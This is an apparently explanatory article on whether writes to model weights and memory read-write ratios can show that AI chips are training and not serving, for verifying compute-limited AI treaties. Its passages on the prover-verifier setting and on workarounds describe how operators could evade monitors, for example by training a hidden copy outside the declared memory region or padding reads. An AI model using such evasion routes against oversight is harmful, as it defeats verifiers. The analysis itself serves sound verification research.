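# Weight Writes and Memory Read-Write Ratios as Evidence of AI Training

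## What serving and training each write to memory

Data centers use AI chips mainly to train models and to serve them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its outputs, until the outputs are good enough. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for its users. The same chips can do both jobs, but serving reads the weights repeatedly without changing them, while training must at some point write new weights over the old ones. Researchers who work on checking compliance with AI rules have listed this difference as one way an inspector might tell training from serving.

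Inspectors need to tell training from serving when rules restrict only training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow continued use of existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover a repeat of that run. Any concentration of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip) would have to be in a monitored facility, where monitors would first have to determine whether the chips are serving existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty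 does not yet exist.

Most other drafts also assume that an inspector can enter the building, but they agree much less on what instruments the inspector would use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven, but on-chip verification mechanisms in only four. If a treaty sets its limit in FLOP, evidence that a chip has trained something is not enough to show a violation. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, so the inspector also has to work out how large the run was.

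### What the chip keeps in memory

The weights of a large model sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips mounted close beside the processor. DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to read and rewrite its own cells at short intervals, every 32 milliseconds in DDR5, a current type of DRAM (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, *Towards Memory Specialization*, 2025). This refresh puts back the same bits in both serving and training, so it doesn't help an inspector tell them apart. The relevant writes are those the processor sends to memory through the memory controller, the circuit that handles every read and write between the two.

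Serving consists of forward passes, in which the chip multiplies an input by the weights of one layer after another to produce an output. For a language model, the output is one token (a word or a piece of one), and the chip repeats the process for the next token. The intermediate results, or activations, go into temporary buffers that later results soon overwrite. The chip also needs attention data, called "keys" and "values", for all earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing this data, it stores it in a KV cache that grows with every token. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) notes that at a context of 128,000 tokens, this cache can reach tens of gibibytes for a single active request. A serving chip therefore writes a lot of data to memory, but it does not write to the weights.

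Training also starts with a forward pass, over a batch of examples, and this time the chip keeps the activations or recomputes them later. It compares the output with the desired one and then runs a backward pass, which works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight: how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and in which direction. The backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Last comes the optimizer step, which uses the gradients to change the weights. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the step for a weight w with gradient g is

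w ← w − ηg

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the change. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Apart from a small correction for the earliest steps, its update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages m and v are the optimizer state. Each arrow means that the new number overwrites the old one, and the next step starts from the new number.

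A large training run spreads this work over many chips. In the arrangement that Huang and colleagues use, every worker holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The workers then pool their gradients and all apply the same update. The largest models do not fit on one chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how each chip then holds a shard of the weights, which changes after every gradient step so that the next gradients are computed from the latest values. Under either arrangement, each participating chip updates the weights it holds, so an inspector would not need to watch the whole cluster to see that steps are taking place.

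The following table compares serving and training. It combines Huang and colleagues' inventory of memory contents with the access patterns that Li and colleagues describe.

| Held in memory | While serving | While training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed; read for every token | Read in both passes, overwritten at the optimizer step |
| KV cache | Appended to with every token | No lasting cache; the same attention data count among the activations |
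| Activations | Temporary buffers, overwritten all the time | Saved or recomputed for the backward pass, then overwritten |
| Gradients | None | Written in the backward pass, one for each weight in training |
| Optimizer state | None | Overwritten at the optimizer step, if the method keeps any |

Huang and colleagues estimate that training all of a model's weights takes six to eight times as much memory as inference because of these extra contents. Memory use isn't necessarily an easier sign to look for than writes, because an operator can reserve memory without using it, or economize on it. Rahman and Tajdari tried both as ways to disguise training.

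Even in training, the weights stay unchanged most of the time. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) treats both the forward and the backward pass as multiplication by stationary weights; only the update operation alters them. To an inspector who could watch only the weight region, a training chip between two optimizer steps would look like a serving chip, with many reads and no writes. The inspector would have to watch long enough to include an optimizer step to see the difference.

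### A write, a changed value and a shifted ratio

People who say that training "modifies the weights in memory" may be making one or more of three separate claims: that the chip writes to the memory region that holds the weights, that the numbers stored there change, or that the chip as a whole now writes more in proportion to what it reads.

A write to memory does not always change the stored value. A program that copies each weight onto itself writes to every address in the region but leaves the model unchanged, as does a server that restarts and loads the same model into the same place. During training, an update can be too small for the number format to record, so writing it leaves the stored weight unchanged. A changed value does imply a write (hardware faults aside), but it does not imply training, because replacing one model with another changes nearly every number at once. Training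 can also run without leaving a lasting change. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which measured the electric current that an AI chip draws, included some training runs that discard every update.

The ratio for the whole chip is the loosest of the three signs, and a little algebra shows why. Over some interval, let R_w and W_w be the bytes read from and written to the weight region, and let R_o and W_o be the bytes read from and written to all other memory. Then

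ratio for the weight region = R_w / W_w

ratio for the whole chip = (R_w + R_o) / (W_w + W_o)

While a chip serves one fixed model, W_w is zero, so the ratio for the region has no finite value. The first optimizer step makes it finite. The whole-chip ratio is finite in both cases, because W_o already includes activations and, in serving, the KV cache. When training begins, W_o also includes gradients, saved activations and optimizer state, which can outweigh the writes to the weights. A fall in the whole-chip ratio therefore shows that the traffic has changed, but not that the weights have. Different prompts from users could also shift the ratio, and an operator could push it back up with useless reads, which add to R_o and use only bandwidth and power.

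Which claim an inspector can test depends on the instrument.

| Instrument | Write to the weight region | Changed values | Whole-chip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write counter that records addresses | Yes, if the inspector knows where the region is | No | Only if it also counts reads and covers all memory |
| Digest of the weight region | No | Yes, between two readings | No |
| Aggregate counter of bytes read and written | No | No | Yes |

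A write counter would sit at the memory controller, where the address of each write is available. *Beyond Hotness* (2026) took address-level measurements by using a profiling feature of Arm processors to sample memory accesses, which it plotted by address and time. It could zoom in on the region for activations and gradients during pre-training of GPT-2, an early language model, and on the KV cache of the newer Qwen3. However, its general plots count loads that missed the processor's nearest cache, so they record reads. An inspector of weight writes would need the same plots for stores.

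A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function, and it changes if any bit of the input changes. Shavit proposes that chips periodically compute a digest of the weights in memory. If two digests match, the memory contents were the same at both times, but the match doesn't show whether or how often the chip wrote to that region in between.

Both instruments depend on someone knowing which addresses hold the weights. Shavit identifies this as an obstacle because different training programs put the weights in different places. An aggregate counter does not need the addresses, but its counts cannot be tied to the weights. Common telemetry is even less detailed. Rahman and Tajdari read nine measurements once a second through Nvidia's management library, NVML, including memory in use and memory utilization. Memory utilization is the share of time the chip spends reading or writing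 its memory. It does not separate reads from writes, so an inspector could not use it to compute even the whole-chip ratio.

### Prover and verifier

How reliable any of these readings is as evidence depends on who controls the machine. In Shavit's terms, the prover develops the AI system and has to show compliance, and the verifier checks it. In domestic oversight, the verifier is a regulator and the prover is a company. Between states, each government may want to verify the other. Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will only do so if it can still appear to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that declared uses of chips obey the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Checking for hidden training on chips declared for serving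 is part of the second task.

Most of the difficulties above disappear if the operator is honest. An honest operator says where the weights are stored in memory, announces when a new model will replace the old one, and runs software that does what its documentation says. A simple counter would then be enough, and it would mainly catch mistakes.

How easily an operator can mislead a verifier depends on what the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who rents chips and controls only the programs that run on them, from a hardware operator, who owns the machines and controls all the software. A cloud provider can read the counters from a layer below the tenant's programs. Readings from a hardware operator's machines are useful only if the hardware itself prevents the operator from switching the counters off or feeding in false numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms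 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the remedy, in which a chip signs its measurements with a private key and the verifier uses the matching public key to check that they came from that chip. The paper also notes that an operator can get around this by altering the workload so that the measurements are authentic but misleading. For example, the operator could leave a copy of the served model untouched in the declared region and train another copy elsewhere in memory. The counter would correctly show no writes to the declared region, and the digest would not change.

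### Why the marker attracts interest

The idea is a few years old but has not been developed much. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discussed how cloud companies might classify customers' workloads, either coarsely from existing billing data or more precisely from technical measurements and customers' own declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite this work under "Modification of weights in memory", an entry in the catalog of verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rate the method's feasibility as medium, with less than three years of development, but say it is unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be. They assume the opponent is a well-resourced state.

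Weight writes are harder for an operator to avoid than other signs of training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the more precise number formats some people expect in training could reliably distinguish it from serving, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats. An operator can change the precision and still end up with a trained model. But each optimizer step starts from the result of the one before, and a run that stored none of its updates would produce no new model. Kimpson defines training by the optimizer step, counting a five-second stretch of recording as training if it contains at least one complete step.

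The argument shows only that gradient-based training must store its updates somewhere. An operator may be able to wait a long time between steps, store the new values in unmonitored memory, or train a small set of added parameters while leaving the original weights unchanged. Whether weight writes can serve as evidence depends on how much each of these workarounds would hinder the operator, and on how much ordinary serving already writes to memory.

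## Serving a language model: reads, writes and legitimate weight changes

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the prompt many tokens at a time and stores their attention data in the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Most published estimates of the read-write ratio in serving describe decode, where reads exceed writes by the widest margin.

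### One generated token

When a server is partway through an answer, the chip produces the next token by looking up the latest token's row of numbers in an embedding table and passing it through the layers. In each layer, the chip reads the weights from HBM, appends one key and one value to the KV cache, and reads the keys and values of every earlier token. By the end, it has read nearly all the weights and the request's whole KV cache. It has written one new KV cache entry, plus any activations that did not stay in the small on-chip caches.

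A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The chip stores all the experts but reads only the weights of the active ones.

In *Managed-Retention Memory*, Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) roughly estimated the ratio of reads to writes for this pattern. They put the new cache entry at a few megabytes at most and the weights and KV caches at tens of gigabytes, which gives a ratio above 1000:1. This ratio covers the whole chip during decode, leaves out prefill and counts the cache entry as the only write. An order of magnitude was enough for their argument for a new type of memory that gives up write performance in exchange for cheaper reads and higher density.

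Leaving out activations is the weakest of these assumptions. Legtchenko and colleagues describe activations as typically an order of magnitude smaller than the weights or the KV cache, which would still make them gigabytes in size. If a chip wrote gigabytes of activations to HBM on every pass, its read-write ratio would be closer to 10:1. The estimate can hold in decode because each pass handles only one token per request, and the activations for so few tokens are small and can largely stay on the chip.

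### A worked example

The effect of serving many users at once is easiest to see with numbers. Let W be the bytes of weights, k the bytes of one new KV cache entry, L the number of tokens in each request's context, and B the batch size, meaning the number of requests that the chip handles together. If the chip writes nothing but cache entries, then for one decode step

bytes read = W + B·k·L

bytes written = B·k

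ratio for the whole chip = W/(B·k) + L

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has W = 140 GB. The size of k depends on the attention design. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) gives 4,096 bytes per token in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With 80 such layers, k comes to about 0.33 MB. In the table, every request has a context of 4,096 tokens.

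| Per decode step | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| KV cache read | 1.3 GB | 86 GB |
| KV cache written | 0.33 MB | 21 MB |
| Ratio for the whole chip | about 430,000:1 | about 11,000:1 |

The figures for a single request agree with *Who Needs DRAM?* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which puts the reads for one token of such a model at 140 GB of weights and less than 1.4 GB of other data. A model of this size needs more than one H100, but each chip reads and writes its own share, so splitting the model leaves the read-write ratio roughly unchanged.

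Batching lowers the read-write ratio because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but writes a separate cache entry for each request. Going from 1 request to 64 cuts the ratio about fortyfold. The ratio cannot fall below L, because the chip reads L earlier entries for each new one it writes. The 1000:1 estimate therefore holds at any batch size for contexts longer than 1,000 tokens, provided that cache entries are the only writes.

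The example also gives a higher ratio than an older model would, because in newer designs several attention heads (the parallel units that do the attention arithmetic) share one set of keys and values. If each of 64 heads stored its own set, k would be about 2.6 MB, within the range that Legtchenko and colleagues assumed, and the ratio for a single request would drop to about 57,000:1.

In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch also makes the chip read more weights. *HBFSim* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which experts Qwen3-30B selected. A batch of 8 needed about 2.5 times as many distinct experts as a single request, and a batch of 16 needed about 3.6 times as many. The read-write ratio starts lower for these models, because the chip reads fewer weights for a single token, and it falls more slowly as the batch grows.

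### Measured reads and unexplained writes

Measured reads closely match this arithmetic. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, wanted to predict the energy used per token from the bytes it requires, so they checked those bytes against the physical traffic. They used a profiling tool to record HBM reads and writes for single decode steps on the GH200, an Nvidia module with 144 GB of HBM on its AI chip. Across three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, batches of 4 to 16 and contexts of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, measured reads differed from the combined size of the weights and KV cache by less than 0.2 percent on average. Lengthening the context raised reads by almost exactly the size of the extra cache.

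Niu and colleagues report that total HBM writes include traffic beyond the new cache entries, and they left writes out of the model they tested. They also switched off several features that production servers use, such as reusing the cache of a shared prompt and moving cache data out of the chip's memory. A smaller check in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also excludes writes. On an H20, another Nvidia chip, its estimated weight and cache reads came within 5 percent of the memory counters for a held-out request.

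This matters because the ratio's denominator, the number of bytes written, is so small. If a chip in the example wrote ten times as many bytes of activations as of cache entries, its reads would hardly change, but at a batch of 64 the ratio would fall from about 11,000:1 to about 980:1. It is safer to say that reads exceed writes than to say by how much. *NebulaSD* (He and Du, 2026) measured memory traffic for Qwen3-8B and found far more reads than writes at every context length and batch size tested.

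### How prompts lower the ratio

Prefill has a much lower read-write ratio, because the chip reads the weights once for many tokens but must store data for each token. In *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026) measured memory traffic in both phases on an unmodified server running Mistral 7B. They used a desktop system with ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, and counted traffic at the chip's last cache before memory, where the count of writes can exceed the number that reach the DRAM.

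The server received one request with a prompt of 1,510 tokens and generated 200 tokens. During decode, the chip read 13.47 GiB per token and wrote very little. The predicted read, based on the sizes of the weights and KV cache, was 13.45 GiB per token. Prefill took 0.4 seconds. In that time the chip read 38.2 GiB, equivalent to nearly three passes over the weights, and wrote 7.9 GiB, a read-write ratio of about 5:1.

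Panigrahy and colleagues attribute the writes in prefill mostly to the KV cache and activations. At their figure of 128 KiB per token, the cache entries for this prompt would take only about 0.18 GiB. The remaining writes, roughly forty times as large as the cache entries counted in the 1000:1 estimate, are therefore probably nearly all activations.

Over the whole request, the ratio is at most about 350:1, well below 1000:1. The share of time spent in prefill depends on what users ask for. A server that reads long documents and gives one-word replies would stay close to the prefill figure, while one that writes long answers to short questions would spend nearly all its time in decode. Some operators also run the two phases on separate chips, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) calls prefill/decode disaggregation. A chip that does only prefill could then show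 a low ratio all day without training anything. One request on one small machine doesn't show how low the ratio would be in a data center, but it does show that an inspector can't infer training just because the ratio is below 1000:1.

### How long contexts change the traffic

Long contexts are often mentioned alongside batching as something that lowers the ratio. In decode they do the opposite. Each new token means one more cache entry to write but a read of every earlier entry, so over a long answer the reads grow with the square of the length and the writes only in proportion to it. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, give the number of earlier entries read over a request as

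T_out·T_in + T_out(T_out − 1)/2

where T_in is the number of tokens in the prompt and T_out the number in the answer. For 500 tokens of each, the chip reads 374,750 entries and writes about 1,000, or 375 reads per write for the KV cache alone. With 5,000 tokens of each, the figure is ten times higher.

The weights' share of the reads falls as contexts get longer. Atmer and colleagues put that share at 90 to 99 percent for small and medium batches. In the worked example, it is 99 percent for one request and 62 percent for 64 requests. With a context of a million tokens, the cache for a single request would take 328 GB, more than twice the size of the model, and the weights would account for 30 percent of the reads.

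Long contexts can still lower the ratio indirectly. They usually begin as long prompts, which need more prefill, and they fill the memory. *LMCache* (2025), which describes software for storing KV caches, reports usage data in which the caches users want to keep far exceed the chip's memory. The software moves them to the host computer's memory or other storage, then loads them back when a later request needs the same text. If a user of the example model returned to a 100,000-token conversation, the chip might write 33 GB of cached data to HBM at once. That is more than the weights of many small models, so an instrument that counted only bytes could mistake it for a change of model.

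Some newer models also overwrite attention data in place. Their layers keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size block that replaces the growing list of keys and values. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* includes this state in its estimate of reads, and a chip that reads the state for a new token must also write the updated version. Legtchenko and colleagues' observation that serving involves no in-place updates was accurate for the models they described, but it does not apply to these designs.

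### Read-only data as a share of memory and of traffic

The *HBFSim* paper gives two figures for how much of serving is read-only, and they seem inconsistent. Hu and colleagues built a simulator for High-Bandwidth Flash, a planned type of memory that would put flash chips beside HBM. Repeated writing wears out flash, so they needed to know how much of a server's data stays the same. They cite a talk at Hot Chips 2026, a chip-design conference, for the claim that about 93 percent of a trillion-parameter model's bytes are read-only. They also calculate that read-only data makes up 40 to 50 percent of traffic for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, with a context of a million tokens. They omit the derivation for lack of space, so readers cannot check it.

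Hu and colleagues present their figure as less optimistic than the talk's, but the two appear to have different denominators. The talk's figure seems, from its wording, to be a share of the bytes held in memory, while theirs is a share of the bytes moved. For a dense model, which reads all its weights at every step, the two shares are about the same. A mixture-of-experts model keeps every expert in memory but reads only a few of them for each token, so its weights can fill most of the memory but account for a much smaller share of the traffic. A context of a million tokens widens the gap further, because the chip reads the entire cache for every token it generates.

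The share of memory that weights occupy also varies with how an operator uses the chips. *Storage Class Memory is Dead, All Hail Managed-Retention Memory* (2025), the slides for a talk by Legtchenko's group on their proposal, puts weights and KV cache at about half of HBM each. Weights would take up a larger share on a server with few users or short contexts.

Neither share is a read-write ratio. If 40 to 50 percent of traffic goes to read-only data, most of the rest is probably also reads, in this case of KV caches, which the chip extends one entry at a time. Hu and colleagues also count some cached data as read-only, such as the entries for a system prompt, the standing instructions that many requests share. An inspector would be wrong to treat either figure as the fraction of memory traffic that cannot come from training.

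### When a serving chip rewrites its weights

Counting writes to the weight region avoids most of these complications, because prompt length, batch size and activation traffic do not affect the count. But operators replace weights for ordinary reasons, and each replacement could cause a false alarm.

Loading is the simplest case. When a server starts, restarts after a fault or joins a cluster to meet rising demand, it copies the weights from storage and writes each of them once. For the example model, that is 140 GB, as much as decoding at a batch of 64 writes in new cache entries over about 6,700 steps, which take under six minutes at 20 steps per second. A reload would therefore add only modestly to an aggregate counter, but it would be unmistakable in a count for the weight region. The Mistral server that Panigrahy and colleagues observed made no bulk copies once the model had loaded,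 so a second load during the run would have stood out there too.

Version changes follow the same pattern. According to Legtchenko and colleagues, a cluster that receives a new model stops taking requests, finishes those in progress and then loads the new weights. They say these updates are typically hours or more apart, though they expect this could change as models diversify. To estimate how much wear a memory must withstand, they assumed, without usage data, one update per hour as a conservative case and one per second as an intensive one. An inspector could probably tolerate hourly updates by asking the operator to announce each one. At one per second, announcements would be of little use without an automatic check of what the operator had loaded.

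A new version also has to be produced somewhere, so under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, an unfamiliar model might appear on a chip used only for legitimate serving and still point to a forbidden training run elsewhere. Servers that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning are a related case, since they receive new weights as the training run progresses.

Sharing a chip between several models need not cause any weight writes. He and Du study speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. In one arrangement they compare, both models run on the same chips. As long as both fit in memory, their weights can stay fixed. If an operator offers more models than the memory can hold, the server has to evict one to make room for another, and the frequency of weight writes depends on which models customers request. A rarely used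 model might be loaded once a day, while two popular models that need the same space could displace each other every few minutes.

Streaming weights from host memory produces far more writes than any of these. If a model is too large for HBM, the operator can keep its weights in the host computer's memory and copy them to the chip one layer at a time, each overwriting an earlier one. The chip then writes the entire model to HBM on every pass. In the example at a batch of 64, this adds 140 GB of writes to each step and lowers the whole-chip ratio from about 11,000:1 to about 1.6:1. The ratio for the weight buffer is 1:1. If the buffer holds one of the 80 layers at a time, the chip overwrites it 80 times for each token a request receives.

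The method is slow. A fast current link between host and chip (PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes) carries about 64 GB per second, so one pass would take at least 2.2 seconds. An H100's HBM runs at 3.35 TB per second, so reading the same weights from it would take about 0.04 seconds if they fitted. Commercial services whose users expect quick responses have good reason to avoid the delay, but an operator running large jobs overnight, or one with too few chips, may accept it. An inspector could ask such an operator to use more chips, which would cost money, or could monitor the copy in host memory instead.

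Atmer and colleagues propose a kind of streaming that would instead reduce the count of weight writes to zero. Light carrying the weights would circulate through loops of optical fiber, and each chip would take the numbers it needs straight into its processing circuits. HBM would hold only the KV cache and activations, so there would be no weight region to monitor. The design has not been built, but it would shift the inspector's attention to the central server that feeds the weights into the fiber.

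Adapters, the small sets of added weights that customize a model, can cause either tiny or very large writes. A provider may keep one base model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer. If the adapter stays in its own region of memory, the base weights do not change and the write is usually a small fraction of the model's size. The provider can also merge the adapter into the base model, which saves some arithmetic on every token. Merging adds a correction to each affected weight and stores the sum in place, the same memory operation that ends an optimizer step. A single merge and a single optimizer update would look alike to an inspector who sees only the writes or only a changed digest. Over time, training would differ by continuing to rewrite the weights after the single pass that a merge needs.

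The hardest case to classify is a model that learns while people use it. Some experimental systems take a few gradient steps on a user's prompt before answering, then keep or discard the changes. Others contain layers whose working memory is a small set of weights, which a gradient rule updates as each token arrives. A counter that reported these writes would be accurate. By Kimpson's definition of training, the first kind of system trains whenever it answers. Whether that matters depends on the rule the inspector enforces. For any one user, a few gradient steps per answer would fall far below the 10²² FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. But if the system carried its changes over from one user to the next, the inspector would have to add up the computation across all users.

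## Pre-training a large model: what one optimizer step writes

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. Limits set in FLOP apply mainly to these runs. A real run with a known batch size, chip count and speed helps show how much a weight write would stand out during pre-training.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) gives the batch size and number of machines for a 70-billion-parameter model, and a report on its predecessor gives the speed. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS. The team released the first version in 2025, then continued pre-training it on about 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. Images and audio are also converted to tokens, so a training step works the same way for all three. The continuation took roughly 8.5 ×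 10²³ FLOP, just under the threshold for an outright ban in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

### How the run divides the model

The run used 512 nodes of the Alps supercomputer, each with four GPUs, for a total of 2,048. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains that the training software split every large weight matrix among the four GPUs in a node, which is called tensor parallelism. The run also used pipeline parallelism, which divided the model's layers into eight successive groups and placed each group on a different set of four GPUs. One copy of the model therefore took 32 GPUs, and the run trained 64 copies in parallel, each on its own share of the data.

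Each chip holds about 2.2 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 4.4 GB at 16 bits each. A batch contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens (about 16.8 million tokens), so each copy of the model processes 32 sequences per step. The calculations below assume that each copy processes its sequences one at a time, in 32 microbatches.

### One step in order

In the forward pass of each microbatch, the chip reads all its weights once and writes the activations that the backward pass will need. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies these saved activations as the critical bottleneck for memory. One remedy is to save only the activations at certain checkpoints and rerun the forward pass to recompute the others when the backward pass needs them. This saves a lot of space but doubles the time spent on forward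 passes. The chip also reads its weights again and writes many of the activations a second time, so using less memory does not necessarily reduce writes.

The backward pass does two multiplications for each weight matrix. One uses the weights to work out how the error depends on the layer's input, and the layer below uses the result. The other combines the saved activations with the error signal to produce the gradient of the weights, without reading the weights. The chip then adds the new gradient to the sum from earlier microbatches, which means reading the old sum and writing the new one.

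By the end of the 32nd microbatch, the chip has read its weights 64 times but has not written to them. The 64 copies then combine their gradients. Xu and colleagues also clip the gradient, scaling it down if its overall size exceeds a limit. The optimizer runs only after this, and the chip writes new weights.

### Bytes per parameter

Most large runs use mixed precision. The chip multiplies with a working copy of the weights, usually at 16 bits, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. For Adam with 32-bit gradient sums, the bytes per parameter are as follows.

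| | Held in memory | Read by the optimizer | Written by the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weight (16-bit) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient sum (32-bit) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Master weight (32-bit) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of gradients, m | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of squared gradients, v | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 14 |

With 16-bit gradients, the memory needed drops to the often-quoted 16 bytes per parameter. The Apertus run uses AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that keeps a second, slower average of the gradients, which adds 4 bytes to each column. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses a leaner recipe that keeps everything at 16 bits with no master copy. It counts 16 bytes moved per parameter: the gradient, both averages and the weight, each written once and read once.

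Whatever the recipe, the optimizer does little arithmetic on each number, so memory speed limits it. With AdEMAMix, an Apertus chip that updated all its own weights would move about 83 GB. An H100's HBM could move that much in 25 milliseconds at its full rate of 3.35 TB per second. The GH200 chips in Alps are from the same generation, so the H100's rate is an approximation. Real software is slower. In tests on an H200, Kukreja and colleagues found that a basic version of Adam reached only 24 percent of the memory's measured top speed. At that rate, the update would take about a tenth of a second.

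Many runs shorten the update further by splitting it among chips that hold the same weights. Here 64 chips do, so each can update one sixty-fourth of the weights and send the result to the other 63. With this method, called a distributed optimizer, each chip keeps and rewrites only a small slice of the master weights and running averages, but it must still write all 4.4 GB of new working weights as they arrive over the network. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia software that sends the updated weights while the next forward pass is already under way. Part of the weight write then happens during the following step, which leaves no clear boundary between the two.

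Kukreja and colleagues go further and remove the separate update phase. Their software applies the optimizer to each small tile of the gradient while the tile is still in the processor's registers, so the gradient never reaches memory. This cuts memory traffic for the update from 16 to 12 bytes per parameter, but the chip still writes the new weight to memory. The method can't be used unchanged in a run like Apertus. An optimizer such as Adam needs the complete gradient, so the chip has to keep a sum until the last microbatch is done and all the copies have pooled their results. Limiting the gradient's overall size also depends on every layer at once, and Kukreja and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover statistics of that sort. Where the method does fit, an inspector would see weight writes spread through the backward pass instead of in a burst at the end.

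### How long a step takes

The time between weight writes follows from how much arithmetic a step needs. In the forward pass, each token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs twice that. A step therefore needs about

6 × parameters × tokens per batch

and dividing this by the cluster's achieved speed gives the time. For Apertus 1.5 70B, the product is 6 × 70 billion × 16.8 million, or 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

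The report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that training its 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures and downtime. That is 312 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. If the later run kept the same pace, its 2,048 chips would finish a step in about 11 seconds. The *Apertus* estimate also includes about 7 percent more arithmetic per token than the rule of thumb, probably mostly because the rule leaves out comparing tokens with one another in attention. That extra arithmetic brings the step to just under 12 seconds.

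The three main stages of the continuation total about 120,000 steps, or 16 days of uninterrupted training. At around 300 steps an hour, the chips rewrite their weights far more often than a serving cluster with hourly model updates, but less often than in the intensive case that Legtchenko and colleagues considered.

Other runs complete each step much faster. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 trained on 1,024 chips with half as many tokens per batch, and Xu and colleagues report 5,474 tokens per second per chip for its first stage, which gives a step every 1.5 seconds. Fan and colleagues reached 13 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with 12,288 newer Nvidia chips. At that speed, the arithmetic in one Apertus 70B step would take about half a second. A real run of that model on so many chips would be less efficient, since each chip would have very few tokens to process.

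To predict the interval, a verifier would need the achieved speed, which can be far below the hardware's peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for more than 40 percent of a chip's peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady pre-training, and 18 percent once the slow periods after restarts are included. A verifier who assumed 40 percent would have expected Beam's steps about twice as often as they occurred. For mixture-of-experts models, the *Beam* report counts only the parameters active for each token, so the verifier would also need to know that number.

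Optimizer steps can also be delayed or interrupted. *Apertus* estimates that its 70B run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. If every batch had 16.8 million tokens, that is one step every 8.7 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds based on the chips' speed alone. During the later project, another job needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team could train only at night and on weekends. An inspector who visited on a weekday in that period might have found no optimizer steps.

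### The weight write as a share of the traffic

In the 12 seconds between updates, an H100's memory could move about 40 TB. The chip uses 4.4 GB of that, or 0.011 percent, to rewrite its working weights. If it also rewrites the full master copy, the share rises to 0.033 percent.

A short derivation shows what controls this share. Suppose a model has P parameters, of which A are active for each token, and that one copy of it occupies m chips and processes τ tokens per step. Each chip achieves F FLOP per second and has a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second. It rewrites 2P/m bytes of 16-bit weights per step, and the step lasts 6Aτ/(mF) seconds. The share of the memory's capacity that goes to weight writes is then

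(2P/m) / (B × 6Aτ/(mF)) = (P/A) × F / (3Bτ)

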